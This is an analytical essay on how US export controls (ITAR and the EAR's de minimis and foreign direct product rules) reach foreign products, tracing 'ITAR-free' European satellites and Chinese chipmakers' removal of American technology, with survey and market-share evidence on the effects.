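# De-Americanization and the "ITAR-free" effect in AI chip export controls

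## How US export controls reach foreign products, and why firms remove American parts

De-Americanization (in Chinese, 去美化) is the removal of American parts, tools, software and staff from a supply chain. It matters because US export controls, which require a government licence before certain goods may go to certain countries or buyers, can apply to foreign products. They can cover a satellite built in Europe or a chip made in Taiwan if it contains American parts or was made with American tools. A manufacturer that removes the American content may be able to sell its product without US government permission.

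European satellite makers removed American parts from their products after 1999, a practice called de-Americanization, and sold the result as "ITAR-free". The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are the State Department's rules for exporting the military and space equipment on the US Munitions List. An ITAR-free satellite contains nothing that ITAR controls, so nobody needs a US licence to sell or launch it. Chinese chip firms took up de-Americanization in earnest after 2019, when the United States moved to cut off the telecoms company Huawei. The same issue now arises in the market for AI chips, where Nvidia faces Chinese rivals. Chips come under a separate set of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department applies to civilian goods and to "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

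A firm can remove an American technology by designing it out, which means replacing it with a comparable one from another supplier, at home or in a third country. Swapping an American etching machine for a Japanese one is a design-out. The firm can also design around the technology by developing something different that makes it unnecessary. *Designing Out U.S. Technology*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives the example of joining several less capable chips in one package so that they perform like an advanced chip, which the firm then doesn't need to manufacture. *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, a CSIS study by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, applies both terms to China's chip industry.

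### How the law reaches a product made abroad

Take a machine that a foreign firm builds and sells for $100, with $30 of controlled American parts inside.

If the parts are on the Munitions List, ITAR applies what lawyers call the "see-through" rule, under which one controlled part brings the whole product under ITAR. The phrase began as a colloquialism and later entered the regulations as "Integration of Controlled Items", according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Navigating the ITAR See-Through Rule* (2025). The part's value makes no difference. Capri (2020), in *Semiconductors at the Heart of the US-China Tech War*, gives the example of a Boeing 737 with $1,000 of ITAR-controlled GPS equipment in the cockpit. The entire airliner comes under ITAR, and anyone who sells it without the State Department's permission risks criminal penalties. So the maker of the $100 machine would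 have to replace all $30 of the parts, because replacing $6 or even $29 would leave the machine under ITAR. Even replacing them all may not be enough if the firm worked from American military know-how, since a defence article manufactured from ITAR technical data also needs State Department approval before it passes to a non-US person. The see-through rule does have exceptions. FAA's *Export Control Reform* (2014), a set of slides from the US aviation regulator, lists one for certain satellite parts once they form an integral part of a spacecraft that the Commerce Department controls.

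The EAR leaves more room because its de minimis rule keeps a foreign product outside US control if its controlled American content is a small enough share of its value. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the EAR, sets the general threshold at 25%. In the August 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the threshold falls to 10% for a few heavily sanctioned destinations, such as Iran and North Korea, and some goods have no threshold, so any controlled American content brings them under US control. These goods include products with American military or satellite parts bound for China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also include certain chipmaking machines that contain an American chip and are bound for those countries, unless an exemption applies.

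The American share is the value of the controlled American content divided by the price of the product. The $100 machine contains $30 of such content, so its share starts at 30%. Replacing $5 of those parts is just enough, because the rule exempts content of "25% or less". Under a 10% threshold, the firm would have to replace $20.

In the numerator, the firm counts only American parts that would themselves need a licence for the machine's destination, so the same machine can exceed the threshold for one country and have a numerator of zero for another. The firm does not count American technology used to design or produce the machine.

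Price changes alone can also determine whether a product is controlled. Capri gives the example of a British underwater listening device worth $950 that contains a $250 American chip, a share of 26.3%. If the chip costs $200 and the device sells for $1,000, the share drops to 20% and the device is no longer controlled. However, BIS requires fair market values and does not accept special prices between affiliated companies. Capri also reports that Huawei had urged its suppliers to use "second incorporation". If a controlled American processor goes into a foreign circuit board that is a stand-alone product, and the board then goes into a foreign laptop, the laptop is free of the control. This rested on BIS guidance rather than the regulations, and Capri warned that BIS might withdraw it.

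The foreign direct product rule applies to products based on how they were made rather than what they contain. BIS has written several versions, each for particular goods and particular destinations or buyers, but most use much the same test. A product meets the test if it came directly from specified American technology or software, or if it came from a plant, or an essential piece of equipment in a plant, that itself came directly from such technology or software. Testing equipment counts as essential. A product that meets the test is subject to the EAR if the product and its destination or buyer also fall within that version's scope.

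The maker of the $100 machine could therefore replace every American part and still face US controls, because the machine was still made with American tools. For chipmaking equipment, BIS also covers machines that contain a chip from a plant with American tools, even if the chip is foreign. The table shows the results, assuming the price stays at $100.

| Controlled US parts left in the machine | ITAR see-through rule | EAR, 25% threshold | EAR, 10% threshold | Foreign direct product rule, if American tools made the machine and the sale is in scope |
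|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | Inside US control | Inside | Inside | Inside |
| $24 | Inside | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| $10 | Inside | Outside | Outside | Inside |
| $0 | Outside | Outside | Outside | Inside |

Whether a sale under the EAR needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the use. The Entity List deals with the buyer. It names foreign organisations that the US government believes act against American national security or foreign policy interests, and sellers need a licence to supply them with items under the EAR, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) explains.

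Listing a company does little to restrict its access to goods outside the EAR, and it does not turn an otherwise uncontrolled American part into "controlled content" for the de minimis calculation. Fuller (2021), in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits*, points out that after the US listed Huawei in May 2019, an American company could still design a chip at home, have the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produce it, and legally sell it to Huawei. In 2020 BIS closed this gap with a direct product rule for Huawei, which covered chips that any factory made for the company with American equipment. BIS later adopted similar rules for other listed firms. A further rule would extend the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms, but BIS has suspended it until 10 January 2027 (*Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for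 Affiliates*, 2026).

### From parts to tools

These rules give firms different incentives. ITAR is all or nothing, so a firm that wants to avoid it has to remove every controlled part. Under the de minimis rule, a firm has reason to replace the parts that are cheapest to replace, but only until American parts make up no more than a quarter of the product's value. Under the direct product rule, replacing parts may achieve nothing, and a firm that wants to escape must look further up the supply chain, to the factory equipment and design software.

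Avoiding American chipmaking equipment and design software is much harder. By Fuller's figures for 2018, American companies accounted for 52% of the chip equipment industry, and three US-based vendors (one of them German-owned) for about 73% of the market in electronic design automation, the software engineers use to design chips. Fuller also reports that an American industry exercise estimated that building a cutting-edge plant without American-made equipment would take four to six years. Even that plan relied heavily on machines that American companies would make in their overseas factories. It might well fail under the current text of the rules, since BIS considers where a tool's underlying technology originated as well as where the tool was assembled.

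Wider legal reach makes it slower and more expensive for foreign firms to avoid US controls, but it also changes what the United States could lose. A customer who designs out a $6 American component merely switches suppliers, while one who stops using American tools helps establish a rival toolmaker that can sell to everyone else.

BIS has recently brought something like ITAR's approach into the EAR. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips when the seller knows they will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), no de minimis level applies in such cases, so the control follows American-origin chips even after a foreign manufacturer has built them into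 its own server. The advanced-computing version of the direct product rule keeps its worldwide scope. A server maker that hopes to supply those data centres therefore cannot avoid the licence requirement by cutting the American share to 25%, and switching to a foreign chip made with American tools may not avoid it either.

### When removal pays

A firm weighing the matter has costs on both sides. Keeping the American part means paying for licences, lawyers and the tracing of parts through the supply chain, waiting for approvals, and running some risk of a cut-off. Removing it means paying for the redesign and, often, accepting a worse or dearer product. Removal pays when

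licence costs + cost of delay + (chance of a cut-off × loss if it happens) > cost of redesign + loss of performance.

A hypothetical example shows how much the chance of a cut-off matters. Suppose licences and delays will cost a firm $3 million over the life of a product, a cut-off would cost it $100 million, and removing the American parts would cost $10 million in redesign and lost performance. Removal pays if the firm puts the chance of a cut-off above 7%. If the product needs no licence today, the $3 million disappears, but removal still pays if the firm thinks the chance of a later ban is above 10%, so fear of future controls alone can justify it. This fits Capri's observation that US agencies grant the great majority of licence applications, but that controls still threaten to make a long-standing supplier look unreliable.

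Firms can react to export controls before the government proposes them. On 5 May 2020, ten days before the US government proposed its tighter Huawei rules, the chief executive of KLA, a large American maker of chip equipment, told investors that the company would consider moving more production to Southeast Asia. Fuller reads this as KLA considering de-Americanizing its own products. It was only a contingency plan, and Fuller thought such plans became less appealing once Joe Biden had won the presidency and wider controls looked less likely.

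Fear of future controls can also discourage firms from removing American parts. The calculation above assumes that a redesign puts the product beyond the reach of US rules. A firm that expects the US government to extend those rules from parts to tools, and then further, may decide that an expensive redesign would keep its product out of reach for only a few years.

The number of affected customers also matters, because much of the cost of redesign is the same however many customers buy the result. Fuller argued in 2021 that for TSMC or a big American toolmaker, building a separate supply chain to serve one declining customer, Huawei, would fail any cost-benefit test, whereas controls on a broad stretch of Chinese industry would lead both Chinese and foreign firms to look for replacements. Fuller expected the Biden administration to keep the controls as they were or loosen them. Instead,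 according to the Congressional Research Service, BIS widened the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022, 2023 and 2024. If Fuller's argument is right, each expansion increased the incentive to remove American technology.

### What the cases have to test

Critics of export controls often combine three claims, any of which can be true while another is false: that controls cause firms to remove American content, that American sellers lose market position as a result, and that the controls lose their effect. For example, a firm might remove parts so minor that American suppliers lose almost no market position. American suppliers might also lose a whole market while the control still works, because the replacements are worse.

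Comparing the years before and after a control doesn't show how large its effect was. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without the control, which is hard to make for China. Beijing adopted a plan in 2014 to build a world-leading chip industry in every part of the supply chain by 2030, and Washington began its current tightening only in 2018, so some American content would have been removed anyway. CSIS says the controls left China's policy unchanged but "no doubt accelerated" its efforts, without estimating by how much. Whitney and colleagues also argue for acceleration, in a study with funding from Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American equipment makers with sales at stake. That doesn't make them wrong, but the dispute is about the size of the effect.

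American companies would probably have lost some market share in China even without the controls, because Chinese policy already restricts foreign firms' access as domestic ones improve, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company's sales can also grow while the controls keep them lower than they would otherwise have been. Some sales are lost because a control forbids them, and a non-US competitor may simply take them over ("backfill"). Others are lost because customers no longer want to depend on an American supplier, and only these losses come from de-Americanization. Two years after the October 2022 controls, CSIS judged the effect on revenue small for chipmakers and larger for toolmakers, and expected it to grow.

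US law no longer reaches a Chinese chip made without American tools, but that doesn't show that the control failed. To judge that, one would have to know how good, cheap and plentiful Chinese chips would have been if China had kept getting the tools. CSIS accepts that the controls held China back in the short term, but worries that over a few years lost revenue will reduce American research and so shrink the US lead. That worry is only as strong as the evidence on market position, because American firms that lose little revenue to the controls would have little reason to cut research.

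## European satellites sold without American parts, 1999 to 2014

In February 1996 a Chinese Long March rocket crashed with Intelsat 708, a communications satellite that the American company Loral had built. Another Long March had failed the year before with a satellite for Hughes, also American, and an insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches. China's launch company set up a review committee and invited engineers from Loral, Hughes and other Western firms, but no US officials (Hoffner 2020, *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”*). The Defense Department later concluded that the committee had very likely led the Chinese to the true cause of the failure, and some feared that the advice would also help China's ballistic missile programme. Hughes and Loral both paid heavy fines.

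The Commerce Department had taken over the licensing of commercial satellites from the State Department in 1996, and several members of Congress blamed its looser rules. But Commerce's licences covered only the satellite, so the engineers had no permission to discuss the rocket under those rules either. In the defence act for fiscal year 1999, Congress put commercial satellites and their parts back on the Munitions List and took away the president's power to remove them. The change took effect on 15 March 1999. Congress passed the act in 1998, before the 1999 release of the Cox Report, a congressional investigation into how China obtained American technology. Later accounts often present the change as a result of the report, but the failed launches led to both.

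From 1999, under ITAR's see-through rule, a single controlled American part made an entire European satellite subject to ITAR. The satellite also could not fly on a Chinese rocket, because US policy barred sending space parts on the Munitions List to China, even for a launch.

### The Spacebus 4000

The French manufacturer Alcatel Space began marketing an ITAR-free satellite in 2002. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line with a version of its Spacebus 4000 model. According to the trade publication SpaceNews, the ITAR-free version won business from customers in China and from others who wanted a relatively cheap launch on China's Long March rocket. Most of this business was closed to American manufacturers, and to European ones that relied on American parts.

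A Chinese rocket launched the first ITAR-free satellite in April 2005. Scoop's *Cablegate*, a leaked US embassy cable from 2009, names three that China had launched: Apstar 6, Chinasat 6B and Chinasat 9. Removing ITAR parts let European firms make these sales, but the sales were backfill, since US law would have stopped American firms from selling to Chinese operators anyway. The government of Turkmenistan, which ordered an ITAR-free satellite in 2011, is a better example of a lost customer, since it could have bought an American satellite and launched it outside China.

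The State Department began to investigate in 2008. Thales Alenia Space replied that it had accounted for all the ITAR-controlled items it had bought and that none had gone into satellites shipped to China. The department then asked for detailed designs and a list of every component, whatever its origin. The company refused, saying that the data were proprietary and that French law forbade it to hand them over. Export Law Blog's *U.S. Threatens Thales Alenia Space over “ITAR-Free” Satellite* describes one of the disputed satellites, the W3C, which China had launched. Three members of Congress reminded the State Department that it could deny export licences in response. This was a serious threat because the company still bought ITAR-controlled parts for its other satellites and its French parent did considerable business with the Pentagon.

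Thales had booked a Chinese Long March rocket to launch Turkmenistan's satellite, then learned that some of the American parts inside could no longer be exported to China. It moved the satellite to a rocket from the American company SpaceX and stopped promoting the ITAR-free design, SpaceNews reported. Thales at first accused the State Department of adding ordinary components to the Munitions List to block sales to China. In a statement on 9 August 2013, which SpaceNews printed in full, it reversed itself and said that American suppliers had been misclassifying their parts since about 2000. The State Department had concluded that the suppliers, not Thales, were responsible for any violations.

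One of those suppliers was Aeroflex, a New York maker of electronics that can withstand radiation in space. It agreed to an $8 million penalty to settle 158 alleged violations, with half suspended to reflect its compliance spending. According to SpaceNews, Aeroflex shipped 100 circuits customised for the Spacebus 4000 to France between 2001 and 2003, and they were later launched from China. The State Department held that this had harmed national security by giving China a more reliable satellite. An export lawyer writing on Export Law Blog doubted most of the charges because there was little evidence that Aeroflex had designed the parts for space, but accepted that the department had a point about the Spacebus circuits.

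The best-known ITAR-free satellite contained American electronics made specially for it. Thales had tried to remove only the parts that came under ITAR, a much smaller job than removing everything American, and it relied on its suppliers to identify those parts. At least one American supplier kept business despite the "ITAR-free" label.

Other European firms did replace American technology. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) describes an ITAR-free redesign that replaced American components with French ones in a star tracker, an instrument that measures which way a satellite is pointing. American companies also told the laboratory that the European Space Agency was directing European firms to non-American suppliers and funding the development of competing products.

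### Two surveys of American firms

For the Air Force study, BIS sent a mandatory questionnaire to 274 space companies and business units and received 202 replies. Respondents reported that ITAR licensing had cost them $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, an average of $588 million a year. That is about 1% of the American space industry's revenue over the period, but 17% of its foreign sales.

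The main complaint was delay. An American firm needs a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before it can hold technical discussions with a foreign customer, and the average wait for one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006. The department denied only about 1% of applications, so refusals explain little of the loss. Compliance cost the big prime contractors about 1% of their foreign sales and the smallest suppliers nearly 8%. More than a third of companies reported some effect from ITAR-free products.

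The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) report *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) drew on 3,780 replies, 995 of them from organisations that exported space products under US controls. About 35% of these exporters said they had lost sales between 2009 and 2012. BIS asked them to choose a range for their losses, then added up the low ends and the high ends to estimate a total of $988 million to $2 billion. Two organisations reported losses above $100 million each, so the total depends heavily on a few answers.

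In the same survey, 257 of the 3,780 respondents, or about 7%, said that the rules had led foreign organisations to design out or avoid American products. The reported figure of 22.5% appears to be a share of exporters only. One very large company described a foreign competitor's ITAR-free satellite, developed so that customers could launch on China's Long March rockets. Some respondents were also designing out American products themselves. One company with a foreign parent had developed a non-American circuit to keep its French product outside ITAR's controls.

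Exporters are well placed to know when a customer turned down an American part or gave up waiting for a licence, but it is much harder for them to know what they would have sold under other rules. A customer might have chosen the European product anyway, and several American bidders can each count the same contract as lost. Respondents also had an interest in looser rules, and neither survey asked the foreign customers. But the 2007 total could be too low, because it leaves out market opportunities that never reached the licensing stage.

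Some of the losses came from confusion about the rules. One company found them too hard to decipher and turned down a Canadian order for satellite magnets, even though the customer said the magnets weren't controlled. BIS concluded that many respondents did not understand the regulations.

Lobbyists gave much higher figures. In 2012, Space War reported an Aerospace Industries Association estimate that American manufacturers had lost $21 billion in satellite revenue. At the rate in the 2007 survey, losses would have taken about 36 years to reach that total.

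### Did ITAR cost American firms their market share?

Critics of ITAR also pointed to the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue, which fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005. Hoffner argues that this statistic misled policymakers and that the impact of ITAR-free satellites is often overstated. Studies that cite the statistic almost always stop by 2008. By 2009 the American share was already returning to its earlier level, and in 2013 it reached a record 69%, while satellites were still under ITAR.

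Hoffner also objects to the 1996–1998 baseline. The industry records a satellite's value in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so revenue in those years came largely from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when ITAR also applied. The steepest fall in market share coincided with the dot-com crash, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar and led Teledesic to cancel its planned constellation.

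Hoffner notes that Thales had dropped its ITAR-free satellites by 2013, before the rules changed, and that the Spacebus 4000 had never really been ITAR-free. Hoffner also argues that Europe and China had their own reasons to build up space industries, such as security and employment. If ITAR drove Europe to compete, it is hard to see why Europe did not invest more in the 1980s, when the same controls were in place.

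The 69% American share of satellite manufacturing revenue in 2013 is weaker evidence than Hoffner takes it to be. American revenue rose from $8.2 billion in 2012 to $10.9 billion in 2013, out of a world total of $15.7 billion, because of a large number of high-value satellites for US government customers, according to Satellite Markets' *SIA 2014 State of the Satellite Industry Report Reveals Continued Industry Growth* (2014). Foreign manufacturers had little chance of winning those contracts. The same figures imply an American share of about 56% in 2012, so one year of government deliveries added about 13 percentage points. But the decline that critics cite comes from the same industry series, which also counted government satellites at the time, so the series is a poor measure of competition whether the American share rises or falls.

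The Air Force study has better figures, which count the commercial communications satellites launched. It counts geostationary satellites separately; these are the large craft that stay above one point on the equator. The geostationary count is a better guide to competitiveness than the overall totals, because American constellations of small satellites in low orbit inflated the totals of the late 1990s.

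| US share of satellites, by launch period | All manufacturing, by revenue | Commercial communications satellites, by number | Geostationary ones only, by number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change (1994–1998; revenue from 1996) | 63% | 84% | 72% |
| Transition (1999–2001) | 52% | 79% | 66% |
| After the change (2002–2006) | 42% | 65% | 62% |

The American share of geostationary satellites fell by 10 points, about half the fall in the other two columns. Much of that decline came early. If satellites take about three years to build, customers had ordered most of those launched in 1999–2001 before the new law took effect. That leaves a drop of only four points for the years when ITAR could have fully affected orders. This supports Hoffner's view that the damage was exaggerated, though it doesn't rule out some damage.

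Hoffner is right about the legal baseline but understates how much practice changed. Under ITAR in the early 1990s, presidents could waive the ban on Chinese launches, and China launched nine ITAR-controlled satellites before control of commercial satellites moved to the Commerce Department in 1996. By the time of Thales's ITAR-free line, satellites with Munitions List parts could no longer use Chinese launches, so the same regulations gave manufacturers a much stronger reason to avoid American components.

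Thales gave up its ITAR-free line after American officials ruled that parts inside its satellites could not go to China, not because customers had lost interest. The controls proved stronger than they had seemed in 2005, but only after China had launched several of the satellites. While the label lasted, customers chose satellites because of it, so American manufacturers could have lost sales even if the label was false.

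Market share also doesn't measure the harm to American component suppliers, the firms that design-outs hurt most directly. A satellite built by Thales counts as European whether its electronics are American or European, so these figures would be the same if every American supplier had lost its European customers. In the surveys, 44% of subcontractors reported an effect from ITAR-free products in 2007, compared with 31% of prime contractors, which hints that suppliers were more affected. Even for suppliers, the effect of ITAR is hard to separate from that of European industrial policy. European governments invested directly in their commercial satellite makers, but if the American companies' account of the European Space Agency is right, some public money went to replacing American parts because of ITAR.

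### The reforms of 2014 and 2024

In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that certain satellites and related items were not critical to national security and contained no technology unique to the United States. The defence act for fiscal year 2013 gave the president back the power to reclassify them. A State Department rule (Federal Register, 2014) moved most commercial communications satellites, some imaging satellites and many parts from ITAR to the EAR on 10 November 2014.

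The transfer greatly reduced the reason to remove American parts from satellites bound for most destinations, because the de minimis rule now applied to the transferred parts. But Congress had banned exports of the transferred satellites and parts to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism, according to *Space Export Controls Update* by the Commerce official Kevin Wolf (2014). Foreign satellites going to China got no de minimis exemption, even if they were going only for launch. Help with fitting a satellite to a rocket or investigating a failed launch, which had got Loral and Hughes into trouble, stayed under ITAR even if the satellite itself had been transferred (*U.S. State and Commerce Departments Reform Export Controls Applicable to Satellites*, 2014).

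The reform kept the ban on China, so a manufacturer that wanted a Chinese launch still had to remove every controlled American part. Hoffner calls China the primary market for ITAR-free satellites, and takes the continued ban as a sign that these satellites were not the real reason for the reform. Hoffner thinks the more likely reasons are that defence budgets were falling while the commercial market boomed, and that keeping the ban made looser rules politically safe. Some congressional staff have still called ITAR-free competition the most compelling argument for reform, though it could have persuaded legislators even if the losses were small.

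American companies were still complaining about ITAR-free competitors in October 2024, when the Commerce Department announced further changes. SpaceNews reported that the department dropped licence requirements for certain imaging and servicing spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and for some spacecraft components going to about 40 allied countries. The government also proposed moving more items off the Munitions List.

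By then the complaints came from newer parts of the industry, such as makers of radar satellites, which can image the ground through cloud and darkness. The new rules eased controls only on radars with a bandwidth of 500 MHz or less. Frank Backes, chief executive of the American company Capella Space, told SpaceNews that no significant commercial operator still worked at that level. Capella's satellites used 600 MHz, and it planned to reach 1,200 MHz, as its Finnish competitor Iceye already had. A buyer such as Japan could get that capability from Iceye without going through ITAR.

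## Chinese chipmakers and their equipment suppliers after 2019

To make an ITAR-free satellite, Thales only had to replace the parts that ITAR covered. Chinese chip firms had much more to replace, because they depended on American technology in their components, factories and design software.

### Huawei and YMTC

After the United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, the company began replacing the American parts in its products. Its phones still used processors designed by its own design arm, HiSilicon, and made by TSMC in Taiwan. The 2020 direct product rule for Huawei then cut the company off from TSMC as well, so replacing American parts had helped it for little more than a year. HiSilicon also lost updates and technical support for its American design software, according to Nikkei Asia's 2021 investigation *US-China tech war*.

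In 2023 Huawei returned with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. (The number is a rough label for the size of a chip's features, and smaller is more advanced.) According to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, Beijing presented the phone as a sign that China was out-innovating the controls, while US officials called the chips low in quality and costly to make. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the chip was years behind American ones. The controls had delayed Huawei by about three years but had not kept it out of the market.

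Huawei's Mate 60 Pro showed that the company had found a Chinese substitute for TSMC, but SMIC may still have used American tools to make the phone's processor. When the United States put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, it barred only equipment uniquely required for chips at 10 nanometres and below. BIS went on granting licences for other equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a congressional investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Many of the machines in a chip plant can make both older and newer chips, so equipment that SMIC could still buy may have helped make the processor.

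Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory in Wuhan, began removing American technology in 2019, when no significant US control applied to it. Nikkei Asia reported that more than 800 people, including suppliers' staff, worked on this full time for two years. They traced the origin of parts, down to the screws and bearings, by checking both YMTC's suppliers and those companies' own suppliers, and sent engineers to check that local toolmakers had told the truth. They scored each supplier for geopolitical risk, counting American parts as the riskiest, and asked suppliers to find alternatives.

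The audit also found many parts that YMTC could not soon replace with Chinese products, such as high-end lenses, vacuum chambers and programmable chips. YMTC kept building production lines with American equipment in the meantime, so the campaign was a precaution. It proved sensible in October 2022, when the United States restricted tools for making flash memory with 128 or more layers, which YMTC had begun to mass-produce in 2021.

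YMTC is a clear case of a firm that removed American technology because it feared a future ban, a fear prompted by the treatment of Huawei. The choice was only partly commercial, because the Chinese state added money and pressure. A state investment fund owned 24% of the company, and YMTC's executives flew to Beijing every month to discuss their progress, including on doing without American technology.

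### What happened to American suppliers

The most careful study of the cost to American firms is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It examines American companies with Chinese customers that BIS had put on the Entity List or two related lists. It compares them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers.

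In the 20 days after a listing, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% relative to what general market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all 156 in the sample together lost about $130 billion. Over the following years, revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6% relative to the comparison firms, but capital spending did not fall significantly. Within three years, the suppliers had not replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in allied countries.

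These revenue and employment figures may slightly overrepresent the worst-hit firms. If a customer was listed more than once, the study's main comparison kept the supplier only if the first listing hurt the supplier's share price more than any later one did. This excluded 17 of the 156 suppliers. Including them gave results that were noisier but pointed the same way.

American suppliers also ended 50% to 75% more of their relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list than they otherwise would have, and formed at least 60% fewer new relationships with Chinese firms. The authors suspect that suppliers feared further controls, or feared that a buyer not on a list would pass goods on to one that was. But the data record only that a relationship ended, not which side ended it, and some customers may have chosen to replace their American supplier. The 8.6% therefore combines sales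 that the law forbade, sales that suppliers gave up out of caution, and sales lost to de-Americanization.

Crosignani and colleagues also compared listed Chinese firms with unlisted ones. The listed firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers barely changed. This is good evidence that the controls caused some of the switching, because both groups operated under the same national industrial policy and had followed similar trends before the listings. Beijing may, however, have pushed the listed firms harder to switch. On the other hand, the comparison misses switching by firms that only feared a listing, because such firms, like YMTC in 2019, would have counted as unlisted.

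Revenue rose at non-US companies that already supplied the listed firms, especially those from US-allied countries. Their profits also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Most of the study's data predate the October 2022 chip rules, which applied to China as a whole rather than to named buyers. Its sample also extends well beyond the chip industry. The study doesn't measure security benefits, so it can't show whether the controls were worth the cost.

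### Reinsch and Allen on cause and effect

Researchers at CSIS have argued both sides of whether the controls sped up China's plans. William Reinsch led the series on design-out. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded its first two papers, the second of which covers chipmaking equipment. Gregory Allen's 2024 paper, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, received funding from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. Reinsch reviewed a draft.

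Reinsch's argument is mainly about the Chinese chipmakers that buy the tools. Chinese officials had wanted domestic chipmaking tools for decades, but the chipmakers ignored them and bought the best machines available, which were often American. Whitney and colleagues argue that after October 2022 the chipmakers' own interests aligned with official policy. Chinese toolmakers won 47% of machinery tenders from Chinese foundries between January and August 2023. American toolmakers also told the researchers that they were losing business to firms from third countries, some of which advertised their lack of American content. One person in the industry described a Japanese toolmaker that was removing American components and promoting its machines as outside the EAR, much as Thales had promoted its satellites as ITAR-free.

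Much of this evidence comes from interviews with companies that would gain from looser controls. By the paper's own account, there is too little public data to estimate how much business American firms have lost to third countries.

Allen replies that China wanted to replace foreign tools long before the controls. A 2006 government plan called for self-sufficiency in chip technology, and a 2015 roadmap set targets for equipment. Chinese firms were to supply half of the tools for 90- to 32-nanometre chips by 2020 and 30% of those for 20- to 14-nanometre chips by 2025. By 2030, they were to produce the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon.

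Chipmakers were not buying in line with these targets. Chinese firms were supposed to supply half of the tools for those older chips in 2020, but by the House committee's figures they held about 6% of the home market for all chipmaking tools that year. A manager at a Chinese chipmaker told Nikkei Asia that nobody had wanted to risk production quality by using untested local machines until the threat of sanctions was close.

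Allen also points out that China advanced fastest in technologies the United States did not control, such as solar cells and electric cars. This refutes the idea that controls are what drives Chinese progress. It is weaker evidence on whether controls speed that progress up, because the United States has tended to control the hardest technologies, where one would expect slow progress anyway. Allen accepts that a technology's complexity predicts progress better than whether it is controlled.

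Allen agrees that the controls made the Chinese government and Chinese companies more eager to replace American tools, starting with the 2018 sanctions on the telecoms company ZTE, and cites YMTC as an example. But building good tools also takes components and expertise. Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts, and the new rules took much of that help away. Research spending at eight leading Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. Allen thinks the loss of foreign help may explain the slowdown, but says there isn't enough data to be sure. Chinese chipmakers were also stockpiling foreign machines, which may have temporarily reduced demand for domestic ones.

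### The Chinese share of the market

Allen estimated that Chinese toolmakers supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, and noted that the research firm Bernstein put the figure at 15%. Whitney and colleagues give 40% for the same year. These estimates differ so widely that only changes within a single series are very informative.

Two sources extend the figures to 2025. The market research firm Yole Group published one, *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase*. The other is the China Semiconductor Industry Association, whose numbers van Gerven (2026) reported in *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*.

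| Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| House Select Committee on the CCP | 6% (2020) | 14% (2023) |
| Whitney and colleagues | 21% (2022) | 40% (2023) |
| Yole Group | 8% (2021) | 23.2% (2025) |
| Chinese industry association, in van Gerven | 25% (2024) | 35% (2025) |

The share has clearly risen since Allen wrote, and Yole expects 39% by 2030. Some of the rise comes from government requirements. In 2021, Chinese executives spoke of an unwritten rule that new plants should buy at least 30% of their tools from domestic suppliers. According to TrendForce (2026), chipmakers that add capacity must now reportedly buy at least half domestically, and Beijing wants 70% for older kinds of chip by 2027. The controls may have led Beijing to tighten these rules, but chipmakers that comply with them aren't necessarily afraid of losing American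 supplies.

CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* (2026) credits the controls with much of the increase and says the 35% share beat the 2015 target of 30%. However, the roadmap that Allen quotes set that target for tools that make 20- to 14-nanometre chips, whereas the 35% covers all tools. The paper also says the gains probably came from equipment for older chips.

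American firms have lost much less market share worldwide. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared global market shares in 2019 and 2024. In deposition tools, which lay thin films on silicon, the Chinese share rose from 2% to 7% at Japan's expense, while the American share held roughly steady, at 61% in 2024. In dry etching, which carves the circuit pattern with gases, China gained nine percentage points and the United States lost four, falling to 59%.

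The American loss was larger in machines that polish silicon wafers flat, where China gained eight percentage points of market share and the United States lost seven. Most of the Chinese gain came in a single year, when China's share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. That timing fits Reinsch's account, though these machines are also simpler than most. China gained almost no share in lithography.

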